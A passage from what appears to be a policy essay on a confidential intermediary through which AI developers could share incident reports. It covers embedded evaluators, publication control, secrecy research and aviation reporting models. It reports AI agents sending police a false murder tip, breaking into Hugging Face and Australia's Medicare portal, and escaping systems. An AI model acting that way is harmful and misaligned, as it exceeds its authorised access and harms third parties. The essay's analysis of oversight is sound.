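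Regular meetings give security staff a reason to get to know each other, which helped the steelmakers in von Hippel's study. But the accord doesn't appear to require signatories to report incidents to each other. CNA reported that on 3 December the companies also agreed to announce by the end of the year how they will stop models from getting into systems "in unexpected ways", and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by the end of January 2027.

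David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader on OpenAI's safety team, called the accord "no substitute for hard law", according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls*. The administration sometimes treats disclosure as compulsory. When Anthropic revealed in October that its agents had sent a Philadelphia police website a false tip about an unsolved murder, the White House said notification was "not optional".

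### Evaluators inside the companies

An intermediary that relies on reports learns only what developers choose to send, but an evaluator who works inside a developer can find incidents it didn't report. In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised outside evaluators "permanent, employee-level access" at Anthropic, and OpenAI made a similar commitment.

Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, but the details of Faculty's access and reporting were still unsettled in October. OpenAI said that month it was finalising contracts with outside assessors, and it reached an agreement with four of them in November. How much any of them has examined so far isn't public.

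Reuters reported in October, citing people familiar with the negotiations, that both companies worry evaluators will carry their secrets to a rival. The measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

Barring evaluators from working for two companies would reduce capability leakage, but it would also make the intermediary much less useful, because an evaluator who sees only A can't notice that B has the same faulty server. The evaluators' employer could address this by keeping separate teams at A and B and having one senior analyst, who sees neither company's models, compare brief descriptions of their incidents, though the companies would have to trust that analyst a great deal.

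They have also argued about who decides what evaluators can publish. Amodei had said evaluators should publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". Yet as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over publication, according to two of Reuters' sources. By 8 October Anthropic's position seemed to have softened, at least with some evaluators.

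Anthropic replied that the account didn't fairly describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before control their conclusions and what they publish. With new evaluators, it said, it keeps the right to approve reports until the two sides know each other better. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over whole reports. It redacts confidential information, and evaluators may disclose whether the redactions were major.

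In the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, for example, two non-profit research groups, METR and Redwood Research, planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. OpenAI redacted non-public information from their report. The two groups also changed the report's structure and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but said they had removed nothing else that mattered to their conclusions.

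METR and Redwood praised the access they eventually got. They also acknowledged that they had worried about discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders in after an accident, and that this had influenced their drafting and redactions. Any intermediary that depends on voluntary access has a similar reason to be gentle. METR and Redwood were unusually open about theirs, and they still found the gaps in the data.

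Outsiders also learn about incidents from employees. In early October, OpenAI fired three researchers for what it said were violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". The researchers said afterwards that "fear and unclear rules stymie AI safety work". The Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times does not establish what information was involved or who received it.

The dismissals should therefore not be treated as proof that OpenAI punishes people for raising safety concerns, or as an ordinary case of leaking. They could still affect incident-sharing, because an engineer who isn't sure what she may tell an outsider will probably tell the intermediary less. A written list of facts staff may pass on would help her, and would also help the company show that it had enforced its rules fairly.

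### Whether protected channels hide too much

The political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson make the most developed case for confidentiality in *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020). Governments often know that another country is breaking a rule but won't reveal their evidence, because doing so would expose their spies or satellites. Companies are also reluctant to share business data that would help prove a trade violation. Carnegie and Carson argue that an international organisation will receive more of this information, and can act on more violations, if it can reliably keep the information secret.

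For example, in 1993 the United States showed the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency satellite pictures of suspected nuclear waste sites in North Korea in a closed meeting. The agency could then press for inspections without the pictures becoming public. Carnegie and Carson test their argument on nuclear weapons, war crimes, trade and foreign investment, using statistics, interviews and archives, and find that protected channels lead to more disclosure.

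This supports the idea of an AI intermediary, but only indirectly. A government that hands over satellite pictures is usually exposing somebody else's misconduct and wants the organisation to act, while Developer A would be exposing its own. The closest match in the study is a company that reveals its own confidential data in a trade dispute, but that company expects to gain from winning the case. Organisations may also introduce better protection when their members already want to share more, which makes the effect of that protection harder to measure.

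The main objection is that a confidential channel can help companies hide failures from the people they endanger. Something like this happened at Southwest Airlines in 2007. Southwest used a voluntary disclosure programme, which normally spares an airline a fine, to tell the FAA that it had missed inspections for cracks on 46 aircraft. It then kept flying the planes for several days with an FAA supervisor's knowledge. The public found out a year later, after two FAA inspectors took the matter to Congress.

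AI developers could misuse an intermediary in the same way. Developer A could report an escape to it, call the matter closed, and tell customers and legislators that an expert body already knows. A could also cite its membership as a reason for Congress not to pass a reporting law. An intermediary that publishes no figures could reassure the public without making its members any safer, as Responsible Care may have done.

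Defenders can reply that most near misses would otherwise stay inside the company. If four engineers know about a blocked escape and the law doesn't require a report, the public loses nothing when A tells an intermediary, and B may avoid an accident. This argument is persuasive for near misses but much weaker for an incident that a journalist or the victim would eventually have revealed, because A might use the private report as an excuse to delay disclosing it to them.

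An intermediary can also publish the facts of an incident while keeping the source confidential. NASA puts many ASRS reports in a database that anyone can search, without the names of the people or airlines involved, so journalists and researchers can learn about hazards that no airline would have announced. With only six AI developers, readers would more easily guess whose agent had escaped, so an intermediary might have to wait until every developer had fixed the fault, or publish a year's reports together.

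An intermediary for AI developers could also exclude accidents and crimes from confidentiality, as ASRS does. When an OpenAI agent broke into Australia's Medicare portal, the agency that ran the portal heard nothing for at least four weeks after the company recorded the breach. If such an intermediary had existed, it could have denied OpenAI's report confidentiality until the agency knew.
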